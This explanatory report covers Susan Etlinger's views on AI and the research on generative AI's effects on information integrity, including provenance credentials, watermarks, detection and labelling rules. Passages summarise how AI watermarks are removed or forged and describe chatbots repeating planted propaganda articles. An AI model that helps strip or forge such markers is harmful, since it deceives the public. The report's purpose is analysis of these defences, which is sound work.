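# Susan Etlinger on generative AI and the information ecosystem

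## Who is Susan Etlinger, and what has she published on generative AI?

Susan Etlinger is a technology analyst in California who studies how data and artificial intelligence affect businesses and the people who deal with them. She is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an independent, non-partisan think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Her best-known work is a 2014 TED talk on big data. Since 2023, much of the public argument about AI has been about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Etlinger's traceable contribution to that argument is mainly one podcast conversation from August 2025, most of which is about business strategy.

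Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered. Spivack's *Synthetic content* uses the phrase a little more narrowly, for material that generative AI tools produce. The information ecosystem is the people, institutions and technologies through which a society makes, spreads, checks and uses information. In *Information Integrity and AI* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy uses "information integrity" to mean how accurate, reliable and trustworthy information is as it passes through such a system. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If someone makes and shares a fake photograph of a flooded street to cause a panic, that is disinformation, but a person who believes the photograph and forwards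 it is spreading misinformation.

### From rhetoric to Microsoft

Etlinger studied rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley. She said in Interactions' *Leveraging Big Data for Good*, an episode of the podcast *The ConversAItion*, that she was interested in how arguments work and how people get others to change their frame of reference. She had expected to become a professor, but she moved to San Francisco, where the jobs were in technology, and began as a technical writer. She then worked in communications and marketing, including in leadership roles at the agencies The Horn Group and Edelman, according to The Org's *Susan Etlinger*. She is also a published translator.

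In 2010 Etlinger joined Altimeter, a research firm that belongs to the consultancy Prophet, and worked there as an industry analyst for about a decade. She first studied what businesses could learn from social media posts, likes and shares, and in particular how software could make sense of material that does not fit neatly into a database, such as the language people use to explain things and, later, their images and videos. She then turned to the norms that companies were setting, often without saying so, for the use of this data. During these years she gave a TED talk, "What Do We Do With All This Big Data?" As the host of *The ConversAItion* summarized it to her, she argues in the talk that people have a responsibility to create meaning from data and should not let data create meaning for them. The talk has had more than 1.5 million views.

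Etlinger was a CIGI fellow by 2019, when she listed the fellowship as one of her two affiliations in *Innovation + Trust*, a slide presentation on AI ethics (Etlinger, 2019). She later said the invitation surprised her because she had no doctorate, policy background or Canadian passport. CIGI wanted her industry perspective, and she described herself there as "a bit of a translator".

She joined Microsoft sometime after early 2021, when she was still at Altimeter, and left around the second half of 2025, judging from later sources. None of her biographies gives the month she joined. In Perficient's *Susan Etlinger, AI Analyst and Industry Watcher on Building Trust in AI*, the transcript of the 2025 podcast, she said that she was "just wrapping up a stint at Microsoft". Perficient, the digital consultancy that makes the podcast, announced the episode on 20 August 2025 in *Susan Etlinger, AI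 Analyst and Industry Watcher on Building Trust* (2025), with a biography that mentions CIGI but not Microsoft. By June 2026, Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) listed her as "Independent / CIGI" and described her Microsoft work in the past tense, as did the *Top 10* (2026) in its sister title, AI Magazine.

Sources also differ on her role at Microsoft. The company gave her title as Director AI and Innovation and said she researched the future of AI, found and incubated new categories of innovation, and worked on business strategy for its research efforts. The Org lists her as a senior director in Azure AI, part of Microsoft's cloud business. Technology Magazine credits her with leading research and marketing programmes that positioned Microsoft as a leader in data, AI and cloud technologies. The marketing is relevant here because Microsoft sells generative AI. In August 2023, the company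 was promoting it to Azure customers as a field with enormous potential for every sector of the economy (Microsoft, 2023).

For part of the period since 2023, Etlinger worked for a company with a large commercial stake in the technology she was discussing. In the *ConversAItion* interview, she had explained her usefulness to CIGI partly by the fact that she was not an employee of Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and so did not have "skin in the game in quite the same way". She was never fully separate from the industry, though. Prophet notes that at Altimeter she also advised technology vendors on their product plans. These ties are not evidence about her motives, but they can help a reader weigh her advice. The 2025 podcast includes advice to adopt AI, which fits the interests of a company that sells it, as well as advice to hold back, which does not.

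### What she thought before generative AI

The *ConversAItion* interview is the fullest statement of the views Etlinger brought to the subject. Interactions, the conversational-AI company behind the podcast, gives no date for it. The interview probably dates from early 2021, because Etlinger spoke of the researcher Timnit Gebru's December 2020 departure from Google as recent news and of a crisis at Google as ongoing. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so the interview is background to her views on generative AI, not a comment on it.

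Etlinger's interest in the responsible use of data began, she said, with a talk at the South by Southwest festival around 2013 or 2014. The speaker, danah boyd, a founder of the research institute Data & Society, described a mother and daughter who had escaped domestic violence and changed their names. When the girl turned 13 she wanted a Facebook account, and her mother agreed on condition that they make it private. Then Facebook made profiles public without announcing it, and for two or three weeks anyone could find the girl. No harm came of it, but the panic the two must have felt stayed with Etlinger, as did the question of who decides such things. In the interview she was retelling boyd's story from memory, so it is better evidence of what moved her than of what Facebook did.

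Etlinger disliked the terms her field used. She thought "ethical" AI had a schoolteacher's tone and made companies think of lawyers and compliance. "Responsible" AI was not much better, because it implied that responsible technology was a separate product from ordinary technology. She repeated a comparison she had heard, that nobody talks about "responsible dishwashers" because people expect manufacturers to build dishwashers properly. Medicine and law have professional norms of that kind, but in her view technology had none that matched its power.

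Etlinger distinguished statistical bias from social bias, a distinction that popular discussion often misses. A model needs statistical bias, in the sense that it has to leave some things out to work. She was concerned about social bias, meaning the racial, gender, ethnic or political prejudice that a system picks up from its data, often in a way that nobody can trace afterwards. She credited the research to others, citing Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, on search results that demean Black people and other marginalised groups, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that facial recognition performed much worse on people with darker skin.

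She then discussed large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper that led to Gebru's departure was about the dangers of these models, and Etlinger concluded from it that finding all the bias in systems that large, let alone removing it, is nearly intractable. The bias then affects search engines, apps, lending decisions and criminal sentencing. This is the closest the interview comes to generative AI. Etlinger discussed how language models pass on old prejudices, but the interview did not cover the possibility that they might produce false content on a large scale.

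Etlinger also did not think better engineering would solve the problem of bias. She welcomed the tools companies were building to detect and reduce it, but the data still comes from society. "Until you fix it in humanity, you can't fix it completely in the algorithm," she said. Her argument explains why a system can't be perfect, but it doesn't address how much a company can improve a particular system, which is usually the practical question.

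She was more concrete about transparency. She argued that a company that builds a model should publish a "data card" showing where its data came from, much as a cereal box lists its ingredients. She wanted the same openness from suppliers and partners, because a rule against using facial recognition in criminal justice, for example, would achieve little if another firm could scrape the same images and use them. She called this record of a model's training data "provenance", a word that in debates about synthetic content usually means the history of a single picture, recording or text.

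Etlinger spoke warmly of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. She said companies found it "a bit of a nightmare" to carry out, but she liked that it started from fundamental human rights and translated them into digital ones. In the United States, she had "high hopes" for consumer protection laws that would forbid the worst treatment of vulnerable groups. In its written summary of the episode, the company Interactions reported that she wanted governments to oversee everything that runs on AI, with ethical principles to match. The transcript doesn't include that demand. In it, she said that society had not yet agreed on how it can and should use these technologies, and she plainly wanted such an agreement.

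### Talks and writing since 2023

It is unclear whether Etlinger has written about generative AI and democratic debate for CIGI, which would be the natural place for her to do so. No such essay appears in any of her biographies, including the magazine profiles of June 2026, but short biographies seldom list essays. The only CIGI publication she mentioned in the 2021 interview was a piece she wrote with two other fellows about women who had inspired them in technology governance.

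Other people have also written for CIGI on the subject, and their work is easily mistaken for Etlinger's. *Data Disquiet* (2024), which covers the governance of the data behind generative AI, is by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a different CIGI fellow with the same first name. *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), a CIGI policy brief that predicts a growing role for disinformation campaigns in elections, is not Etlinger's either.

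One of the two remaining talks is "The business of responsible AI", a keynote she gave as a Microsoft director at FWD50, a Canadian conference on digital government. FWD50's *Susan Etlinger* describes the talk in one sentence, which lists the current state of AI ethics in industry, the lessons so far, and the next three to five years as its topics. It includes neither the date nor the text of the talk. The latest year in the accompanying biography is 2020, so the keynote may well predate 2023, and it cannot support any claim about her views on generative AI.

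The other is the podcast, episode 67 of *What If? So What?*, for which Perficient has published a full transcript. Its thesis is that leaders should ask whether they should hand a task to AI as well as whether they can, because people learn by doing the work themselves. Etlinger had no doubt that the technology is as disruptive as people say. She borrowed her explanation from the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that AI needs plentiful data, affordable computing power and good algorithms. She said that the data and computing power had arrived and had made the algorithms much better.

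Much of the conversation is about the slogan "AI-first". The best interpretation Etlinger had heard was that a company considers AI for a task before other technologies, and asks whether AI would let it do something it otherwise couldn't. Sometimes a simpler tool is enough, and companies should also consider AI's environmental impact. She thought fear of missing out was driving many executives. She then applied the same test to AI agents, systems that carry out a process from start to finish. Ordering a product online is simple enough to automate, but a company may want to keep more people involved in other processes.

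Her main example came from early in her career, when she managed communications for a chief information officer and ran the quarterly review of a 700-person technology organisation. She had to get figures on finances, outages and call centres from 80 colleagues, and she often cried at her desk at eleven at night. When she complained, a senior manager told her that she was doing strategy work, and that what felt like pestering people was called stakeholder management. A company could automate much of that job today, and Etlinger thinks it should. But the job taught her finance, operations and how systems work, and she does not know how the next person will learn them. She admitted that she had not fully worked the point out. This is one person's experience, and junior staff might learn the same things some other way, but the lost learning is a real drawback that a calculation of hours saved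 would miss.

Her practical advice was more encouraging. She said a company should find a compelling, fairly easy task to automate, learn from it, and start now, because the advantage compounds. She added that those who started earlier were seeing compounded results, "both positive and possibly also negative".

In the episode, Etlinger touches on the information ecosystem when she asks who will write today's history if AI takes over the work of historians, and when she points out that AI models represent only a small fraction of the world's languages. Neither she nor the host, Jim Hertzfeld, mentions misinformation, disinformation, journalism or elections. Neither uses the word "trust" in the conversation, though it is in the episode's title.

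## What harm to information does she describe, and does the evidence bear it out?

Etlinger does not argue in any of her traceable talks or interviews that generative AI floods people with fakes, weakens trust in true information or takes income from journalism, though she may have done so elsewhere. She comes closest in the 2025 podcast, when she asks who will write history and remarks on how few languages AI models cover. Both points concern what AI might leave out of the record rather than false content.

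In an interview with the speakers' bureau SPEAKING.com during her Altimeter years, before generative AI became a public issue, Etlinger said the biggest misconception about AI was that it would inevitably control or replace people. She described it as a tool and said people must decide how to use it. She also recalled speaking at a government agency about the strategic use of data on the morning after the American election of November 2016, when two of the other speakers did not turn up. "Bad data" had become the scapegoat for the surprise result, and the session became a discussion of cognitive bias and the limits of data analysis. So she was interested in how people interpret information as well as in its quality, and much of the dispute about generative AI depends on the difference between the two.

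The case that generative AI harms the information ecosystem has to come from people other than Etlinger. Their evidence is relevant to whether the harm is real, but it doesn't show what she thinks.

### Cheaper and more convincing fakes

The usual argument starts from the claim that synthetic content is becoming cheaper and more convincing while checking it is becoming harder. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report, about whole websites and documents as well as pictures and recordings. They offer it as background and do not measure it.

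Lower costs matter most to people who deceive for money. If a made-up story earns $5 from advertising, cutting the cost of writing it from $50 to five cents makes it profitable to produce thousands. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta similarly argues that the threat is mainly economic, and that spammers and scammers were the heaviest early users of the technology. Her point is plausible, though the Initiative has an interest in the problem because it promotes tools that record where content came from. Income from such stories depends on the platforms. In *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, Hopke (2026) blames their algorithms for favouring, and paying for, material that provokes strong emotion, which she argues adds to the spread of "AI slop", as mass-produced synthetic content is popularly known.

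An early case shows that a fake can fool many people without being perfect. In March 2023 somebody used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket. Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, reported that the picture fooled nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an online poll by the science influencer Hank Green, even though the hands were visibly mangled. The poll was informal and its respondents chose themselves, so the share is weak evidence about the public at large. Similar images of Donald Trump being arrested, from the week before, fooled fewer people. One likely reason is that every news bulletin would have led with an arrest, so people could tell the images were fake when none did, while few had any reason to check what the Pope was wearing.

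By 2023 commentators mainly feared that there would be more such content, that it would be better made, and that its makers would tailor it to each reader. All three fears were largely speculative, and there is a good objection to each.

More false content does harm only if people see and believe it. Most people look at a tiny fraction of what is online, and those who want false stories could already find plenty. Better quality may not matter much either, since a propagandist can easily put a false caption on a real photograph. A language model can tailor a message to each voter, but the sender still needs to know something about those voters and find a way to reach them.

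These objections are strongest against the idea that volume alone will overwhelm people, and weaker against a chatbot that argues with someone at length, which few people had tried in 2023. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, as the sceptics expected. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do the same.

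There is much less evidence on the effects outside experiments. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports published between 2019 and 2024 and found few measurements of impact. It then held a workshop with sixteen people, including some who investigate abuses of generative AI and some with experience of measuring change. They identified four questions that any serious attempt at measurement would have to answer, including how to detect AI-made content reliably. Researchers who cannot tell which posts are synthetic cannot count them, or work out how many people saw them and whether those people changed their minds. The lack of measured harm in this literature is therefore weak evidence that the harm is small, though it is no evidence that the harm is large.

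### Doubt about genuine evidence

Fakes can also do damage by making people doubt genuine evidence. Once people know that fakes exist, a liar can exploit that doubt, an advantage called the "liar's dividend." In *Distrust of Everything*, a 2023 interview by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the reporter Tiffany Hsu gave the example of a politician photographed taking drugs. The politician only has to say that AI made the picture. Detection software is not good enough to settle the matter, so voters have to decide for themselves whom to believe.

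The voters need not be foolish for this to work. Suppose a viewer thinks a rumour about a minister has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 50% chance that a video of the event will appear. If it is false, there is a chance *f* that someone will fake one. After seeing a video, the viewer should put the probability that the rumour is true at

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × *f*).

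The answer is about 85% when fakes are hard to make and *f* is 1%, but about 18% when they are easy to make and *f* is 25%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any others: the more likely a fake is, the less a genuine video proves. This viewer has lost most of the value of real evidence without being deceived. The viewer can recover some of it by asking who filmed the video and who published it, since a newsroom with a reputation to lose is less likely than an anonymous account to pass on a fake.

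Experiments support part of this argument. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by responses that the politician might have given. Across party lines, politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. These false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

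So an individual politician can benefit from false denials, at least in a survey. These experiments don't support the broader fear that repeated false denials will wear away trust in everything, though a single survey could hardly detect a change that takes years. The result for video is the most likely to be out of date. The study appeared in early 2024, before realistic AI video was cheap and common, and people who have since seen many convincing fakes may find it easier to believe a politician who calls a real recording false.

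### Readers who no longer visit

If people rely more on trusted publishers to tell them what is real, it matters whether those publishers can stay in business. A news site pays its reporters with money from advertising and subscriptions, which depend on people visiting the site. When a search engine or chatbot answers a question itself, the reader has less reason to visit, although the answer may depend on the site's reporting. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) warns that AI is disrupting the economics of the news media in this way. It adds that AI interfaces are becoming gatekeepers that often obscure their sources, in which case the publisher may not get credit either.

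Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) build an economic model of the problem in *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem*. News producers make true or false content and earn money from visits, and consumers differ in how well they can tell true from false. In the model, AI makes information easier to process and pass on, which is a benefit. It also threatens the producers' business model, changes the cost of misinformation relative to true reporting, and alters consumers' ability to judge quality. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet conclude that without adequate regulation, the amount of true information may fall and the share of misinformation may rise.

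Both could happen at once because an investigation may take months, while an invented story takes minutes. A fall in income per visit can therefore make investigations unaffordable while invented stories remain profitable. But a model of this kind can only show that the outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on how many visits publishers lose and whether they find other income, such as payment from AI companies for the use of their articles.

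Pew Research Center (2025) followed the Google searches of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The difference is large, but it probably overstates the effect of the summaries. Google tends to show them for questions that a few sentences can answer, and some of those searches would have ended without a click anyway. The figures also cover all websites, not just news, and measure clicks rather than income. They are consistent with the claim that AI answers take readers from publishers, but they do not show how much journalism has been lost as a result.

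Etlinger's worry about the historian's job is similar, though she did not extend it to reporters. A chatbot can summarise what people have already found out and written down. If nobody pays people to find things out, later summaries will have less to draw on.

### Chatbots as a source of news

The loss of visits would matter less if the answers were as reliable as the reporting they replace. Columbia Journalism Review's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025) points out that many language models are trained on journalism but do not follow its standards when they rework it. A chatbot's user may not get the source of a claim, or a correction if the claim is wrong, both of which a newspaper is expected to provide.

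This also gives propagandists a new way to reach the public. Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine, describes thousands of fabricated articles that accused NATO of deliberately escalating the war in Ukraine and Poland's leaders of corruption or incompetence. Several chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, later repeated these falsehoods to people in Poland who asked about NATO or the war.

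These articles can have an effect even if hardly anyone reads them, because a chatbot that picks them up through its training data or web search can repeat their claims to someone who wasn't looking for propaganda. The case therefore weakens the objection that extra false content makes little difference because few people will look at it. A handful of bad answers shows that this can happen, but judging the danger requires knowing what share of answers repeat such claims and how many people believe them.

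### Elections and public debate

The largest claim is that all this damages democracy. In its 2025 brief, CIGI called further erosion of trust in institutions the "foreseeable consequence" of more sophisticated disinformation campaigns, which may target people individually. This is a forecast, and the finding that tailoring adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness counts against the part about individual targeting.

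*Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections* is more careful about what has already happened. It finds that AI-made content has "not yet decisively changed election outcomes", but that experiments and real cases suggest it is likely to be a major challenge for democracy. It distinguishes three harmful uses of generative AI in elections: deception, pollution of the information system, and harassment.

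Harassment is easy to overlook in a debate about what is true or false because it can work even when nobody is fooled. A candidate who finds humiliating fake images of herself online may withdraw from public life even if every viewer knows they are fake. Counting deceived voters or comparing election results would miss that loss, so a fair test of the harm to democratic debate would also have to include who has stopped taking part.

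## What remedies does she discuss, and how well do they work?

The recommendations that can be traced to Etlinger are about how companies should build and use AI, such as by disclosing the sources of training data and asking whether to automate a task at all. None is about what to do with a fake once it is circulating. She welcomed privacy and consumer protection laws but proposed no specific rules of her own.

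She has also written about governing social media companies, in "What's So Difficult about Social Media Platform Governance?", an essay in CIGI's collection *Models for Platform Governance*. It came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what she would do about generative AI. Her name does not appear in CIGI's *Sitemap* (2024), the index of the think tank's Substack newsletter for that year, though CIGI may publish work that the newsletter leaves out. Her views on signed photographs, watermarks, AI labels and the European Union's AI law are therefore unknown, and the evidence on whether these remedies work comes from other people.

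### Provenance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops Content Credentials, the best-known standard for documenting the provenance of a picture or recording. Microsoft, Etlinger's employer until about 2025, belongs to the coalition along with Adobe, Intel and Truepic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*. None of her biographies connects her with the coalition's work.

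Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if even one pixel did. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

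At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and brightens it. The camera's hash no longer matches, so the editing software writes a second record with a new hash and a list of the edits. It attaches the camera's record as the picture's earlier history and signs the whole record. When a reader clicks on the credential, software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one and checks whether it recognises the signers. The reader then sees who took the picture, or at least which camera, and how it was edited. If someone has since added a shark to the water, the hashes differ and the check fails.

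But the record is easy to lose. It is usually stored as metadata, information kept in the file alongside the image. GetReal Security's *Today's Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* points out that people can strip metadata by accident as well as on purpose. A screenshot of the flood picture has no credential, and neither does a copy from a website that discards metadata when it compresses images. A missing credential therefore doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because a genuine photograph can lose its credential when someone forwards it to a friend.

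A valid signature confirms only the source of a file and its recorded changes. The photographer could still have staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen showing a fake, and a newspaper could run a photo of last year's flood under today's date. The signing equipment can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates behind its credentials after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it had not taken.

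A credential also does not mean that the content is real. The Tech Policy Press article describes a C2PA-compliant video of a synthetic version of the author Nina Schick. The record is there so that viewers know the video is synthetic. This is a sensible use of the technology, but it depends on the maker's honesty.

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures have credentials. Suppose a picture seems equally likely to be real or fake, and no fake has a camera's credential. If 5% of genuine pictures have one, its absence lowers the probability that the picture is real from 50% to about 49%. If 95% do, the probability falls to about 5%. Near-universal adoption would therefore make the system much more useful, but also much harsher on people who can't sign their pictures or are afraid to, such as a witness filming police violence on an old phone.

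The human rights group WITNESS addressed part of this problem in testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee. It wanted provenance to be optional, and asked Congress to prohibit systems from including personal data by default. That would protect the witness from exposure, but it would not help if the public had learned to distrust unsigned video. A workshop note from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warns that a provenance system has to work across countries and cultures to be effective. The note calls provenance "critically important" but concedes that it is imperfect and limited.

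Organisations that want to protect their own announcements have an easier task. Britain's and Canada's cyber security agencies have published joint guidance on this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era* summarises it as a call for organisations to handle the provenance of their public information better. An election office that signs all its notices lets voters check a suspicious one, even if nobody else adopts the standard, provided the voters know they can.

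### Watermarks and detection software

A watermark is a signal placed in AI output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. In a picture, it can be a pattern of pixel changes too small to see. Because the signal is part of the image, it can survive a screenshot that would remove a credential. According to GetReal Security, companies have begun to use watermarks such as TrustMark and SynthID as a backup for credentials.

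Watermarking text is harder, since there are no pixels to adjust. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, did it by influencing the model's choice of words. Before the model picks each word, software uses the previous one to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can count the green words. Suppose each list holds half the vocabulary. In 200 words by a human, about 100 should be green. If 130 are, the excess in standard deviations is

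(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2.

Chance alone would produce this many green words in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. A single sentence is too short for this test, and rewriting the text, by hand or with another model, gradually removes the signal.

Picture watermarks can also be removed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, by adding random noise to a picture until the hidden pattern was gone and then using an AI model to rebuild the picture. Watermarks that affect a picture's composition, and not just its pixels, held up better. Someone who learns to copy a watermark could also put it on a genuine photograph to make it look fake, which would help a politician who wants to deny that the photograph is real.

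The more basic limitation is that somebody has to apply the watermark, as the Wilson Center's *Make Your Mark (On “Deepfakes”)* notes in its definition. A company can build one into its own service but has much less control over a model that people download and run themselves. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code.

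Detection software looks for traces that AI generation tends to leave, such as inconsistent lighting or unusual pixel patterns, so it doesn't need the maker's cooperation. But even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when most of what it checks is real. For example, a detector might check 1,000 images, of which 100 are synthetic. If it catches 90 of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 real ones, a third of its 135 flags are wrong.

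If 10 of the 1,000 images are synthetic, the same detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags about 50 real ones, so roughly 85% of its flags are wrong. If half the images are synthetic, about 5% of its flags are wrong. A detector is therefore more useful to a newsroom examining a picture it already has reason to doubt than to a platform scanning every upload. These figures assume that the detector works equally well on all images, but a new generator may leave traces that were not in the detector's training data.

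Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* reports a discussion in which experts asked what the limits of detection are and who is supposed to use it. The second question deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a forensic analyst can weigh "78% likely to be AI" against other evidence, but a person scrolling through a phone will probably read it as yes. GetReal Security argues that forensic analysis remains critical because credentials can't eliminate deepfakes. The company sells such analysis, but its argument is sound, since people who want to deceive will not attach honest credentials.

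### Transparency

A label shows the reader the result of all this, usually in a few words such as "AI-generated". AI Singapore (2026), a national research programme, held a roundtable on whether companies and regulators can and should separate AI-made from human-made content. Whether they should is a fair question because the origin of content doesn't determine whether it is true, so a reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" will often be wrong.

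Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers tend to make this mistake. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, they ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". People seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision, so a label that explained what the AI had done might do less damage to true stories.

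Labels on images have a similar effect on belief but a weaker one on sharing. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might be misleading. All the labels reduced belief in the claims that came with the images. Labels stating only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. People gave these answers in a survey, and they may not notice a label at all when scrolling through a real feed.

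Labels do even less to reduce the effect of an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, yet it made no significant difference to how far their views moved or whether they would share the message. That may be reasonable, since a good argument for a policy is just as good when a machine writes it, but it means that labels offer little protection against persuasive chatbots.

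A warning can also fail when people believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who were told the video was fake, and believed it was, still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

All these experiments labelled every item correctly, which platforms often fail to do. *Human or AI*, a study from the Canadian policy institute The Dais, compares how the major social media platforms label AI content. A platform can ask users to declare AI content, read the credentials or watermarks in a file, or run its own detector. But users may not be honest, metadata goes missing, and detectors make mistakes. Meta ran into another problem in 2024, when photographers complained that its "Made with AI" label was appearing on real photographs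 after minor edits. It changed the wording to "AI info", which is less likely to be wrong but gives the reader less information.

Outside tests suggest that platforms fail to label most AI content. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 pieces of AI-made content on several large platforms for *Tech Platforms Promised to Label AI Content*, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them. The Washington Post (2025), in *We Uploaded a Fake Video to 8 Social Apps*, found that only YouTube told users the video was not real, and only in the description, where few people would look. Partial labelling may also make unlabelled content more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that people thought false headlines without a warning were more accurate when other false headlines carried one. They tested fact-checkers'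 warnings, but readers could easily treat a missing AI label the same way.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a large test of disclosure outside the laboratory. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to *Political Campaigns Have Poured $137 Million on AI-Made Ads* (Fortune, 2026). The true share may be higher, because researchers are more likely to miss a convincing AI video that doesn't mention AI. The figure counts videos, not viewers, and covers everything from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A missing label matters much less on a generic picture of a factory than on words a candidate never spoke.

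The midterms mainly show what happens when disclosure rules are patchy. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on AI in campaign advertising, which left it largely to state laws and platform policies.

### Governance

China and the European Union have both made disclosure compulsory. Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a marker in the file's metadata. Its rules apply to platforms and users as well as AI companies. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, as far as is technically feasible. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for plainly artistic or satirical work. They must also disclose when text that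 informs the public about matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act does not require people who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes to disclose them.

These duties apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems that were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether the duties have changed what Europeans see online.

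Canada relies on a voluntary code that its government published in September 2023. Companies that sign it promise to develop a free and reliable way to detect their systems' output, starting with sound and pictures, and to identify as AI any system that people might mistake for a human. They also promise to describe the kinds of data they used for training, which is similar to the data card Etlinger recommended. They face no penalty for breaking these promises. A bill with binding rules, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Dais also identifies gaps in Canada's regulation of generative AI.

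The best argument for binding rules is that marking and labelling work well only if nearly everyone does them, but any one company has little reason to go first. A generator that marks its pictures may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a platform gains little from reading credentials that few files carry. A law can require all of them to act at once. Under voluntary labelling, platforms missed about 70% of the AI content in Indicator's test, which supports this argument, although a law would not by itself make the technology more reliable.

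Free expression is a serious objection, as a California case shows. A 2024 state law against deceptive election deepfakes required parodies to carry a label. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law that year and struck it down in 2025. The judge noted that a label of the required size would have filled the screen. The EU's lighter duty for satire avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as satire.

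Enforcement is difficult too. To punish a company for unmarked output, a regulator has to prove that the output came from the company's system, and a detector whose flags are wrong a third of the time is poor evidence. It is easier to test the system directly by requesting a thousand pictures and counting how many carry the mark. That works for a company with an office in Europe, but not for a foreign propagandist with a downloaded model, whose unlabelled fakes may look more believable if most other AI content carries a label.

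For this reason, disclosure rules are not enough. The Forum on Information and Democracy discusses transparency duties and technical measures alongside teaching people about AI and information. It also traces some of the risk to how companies design and deploy their models, which a label added afterwards does not change. AI Singapore's options include blocking false content and slowing its spread. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), an American think tank, also lists hashing and filtering. Hashing helps against harassment, which labels do little to prevent. Once somebody has identified a sexual deepfake, for example, a platform can store its digital fingerprint and block further copies.

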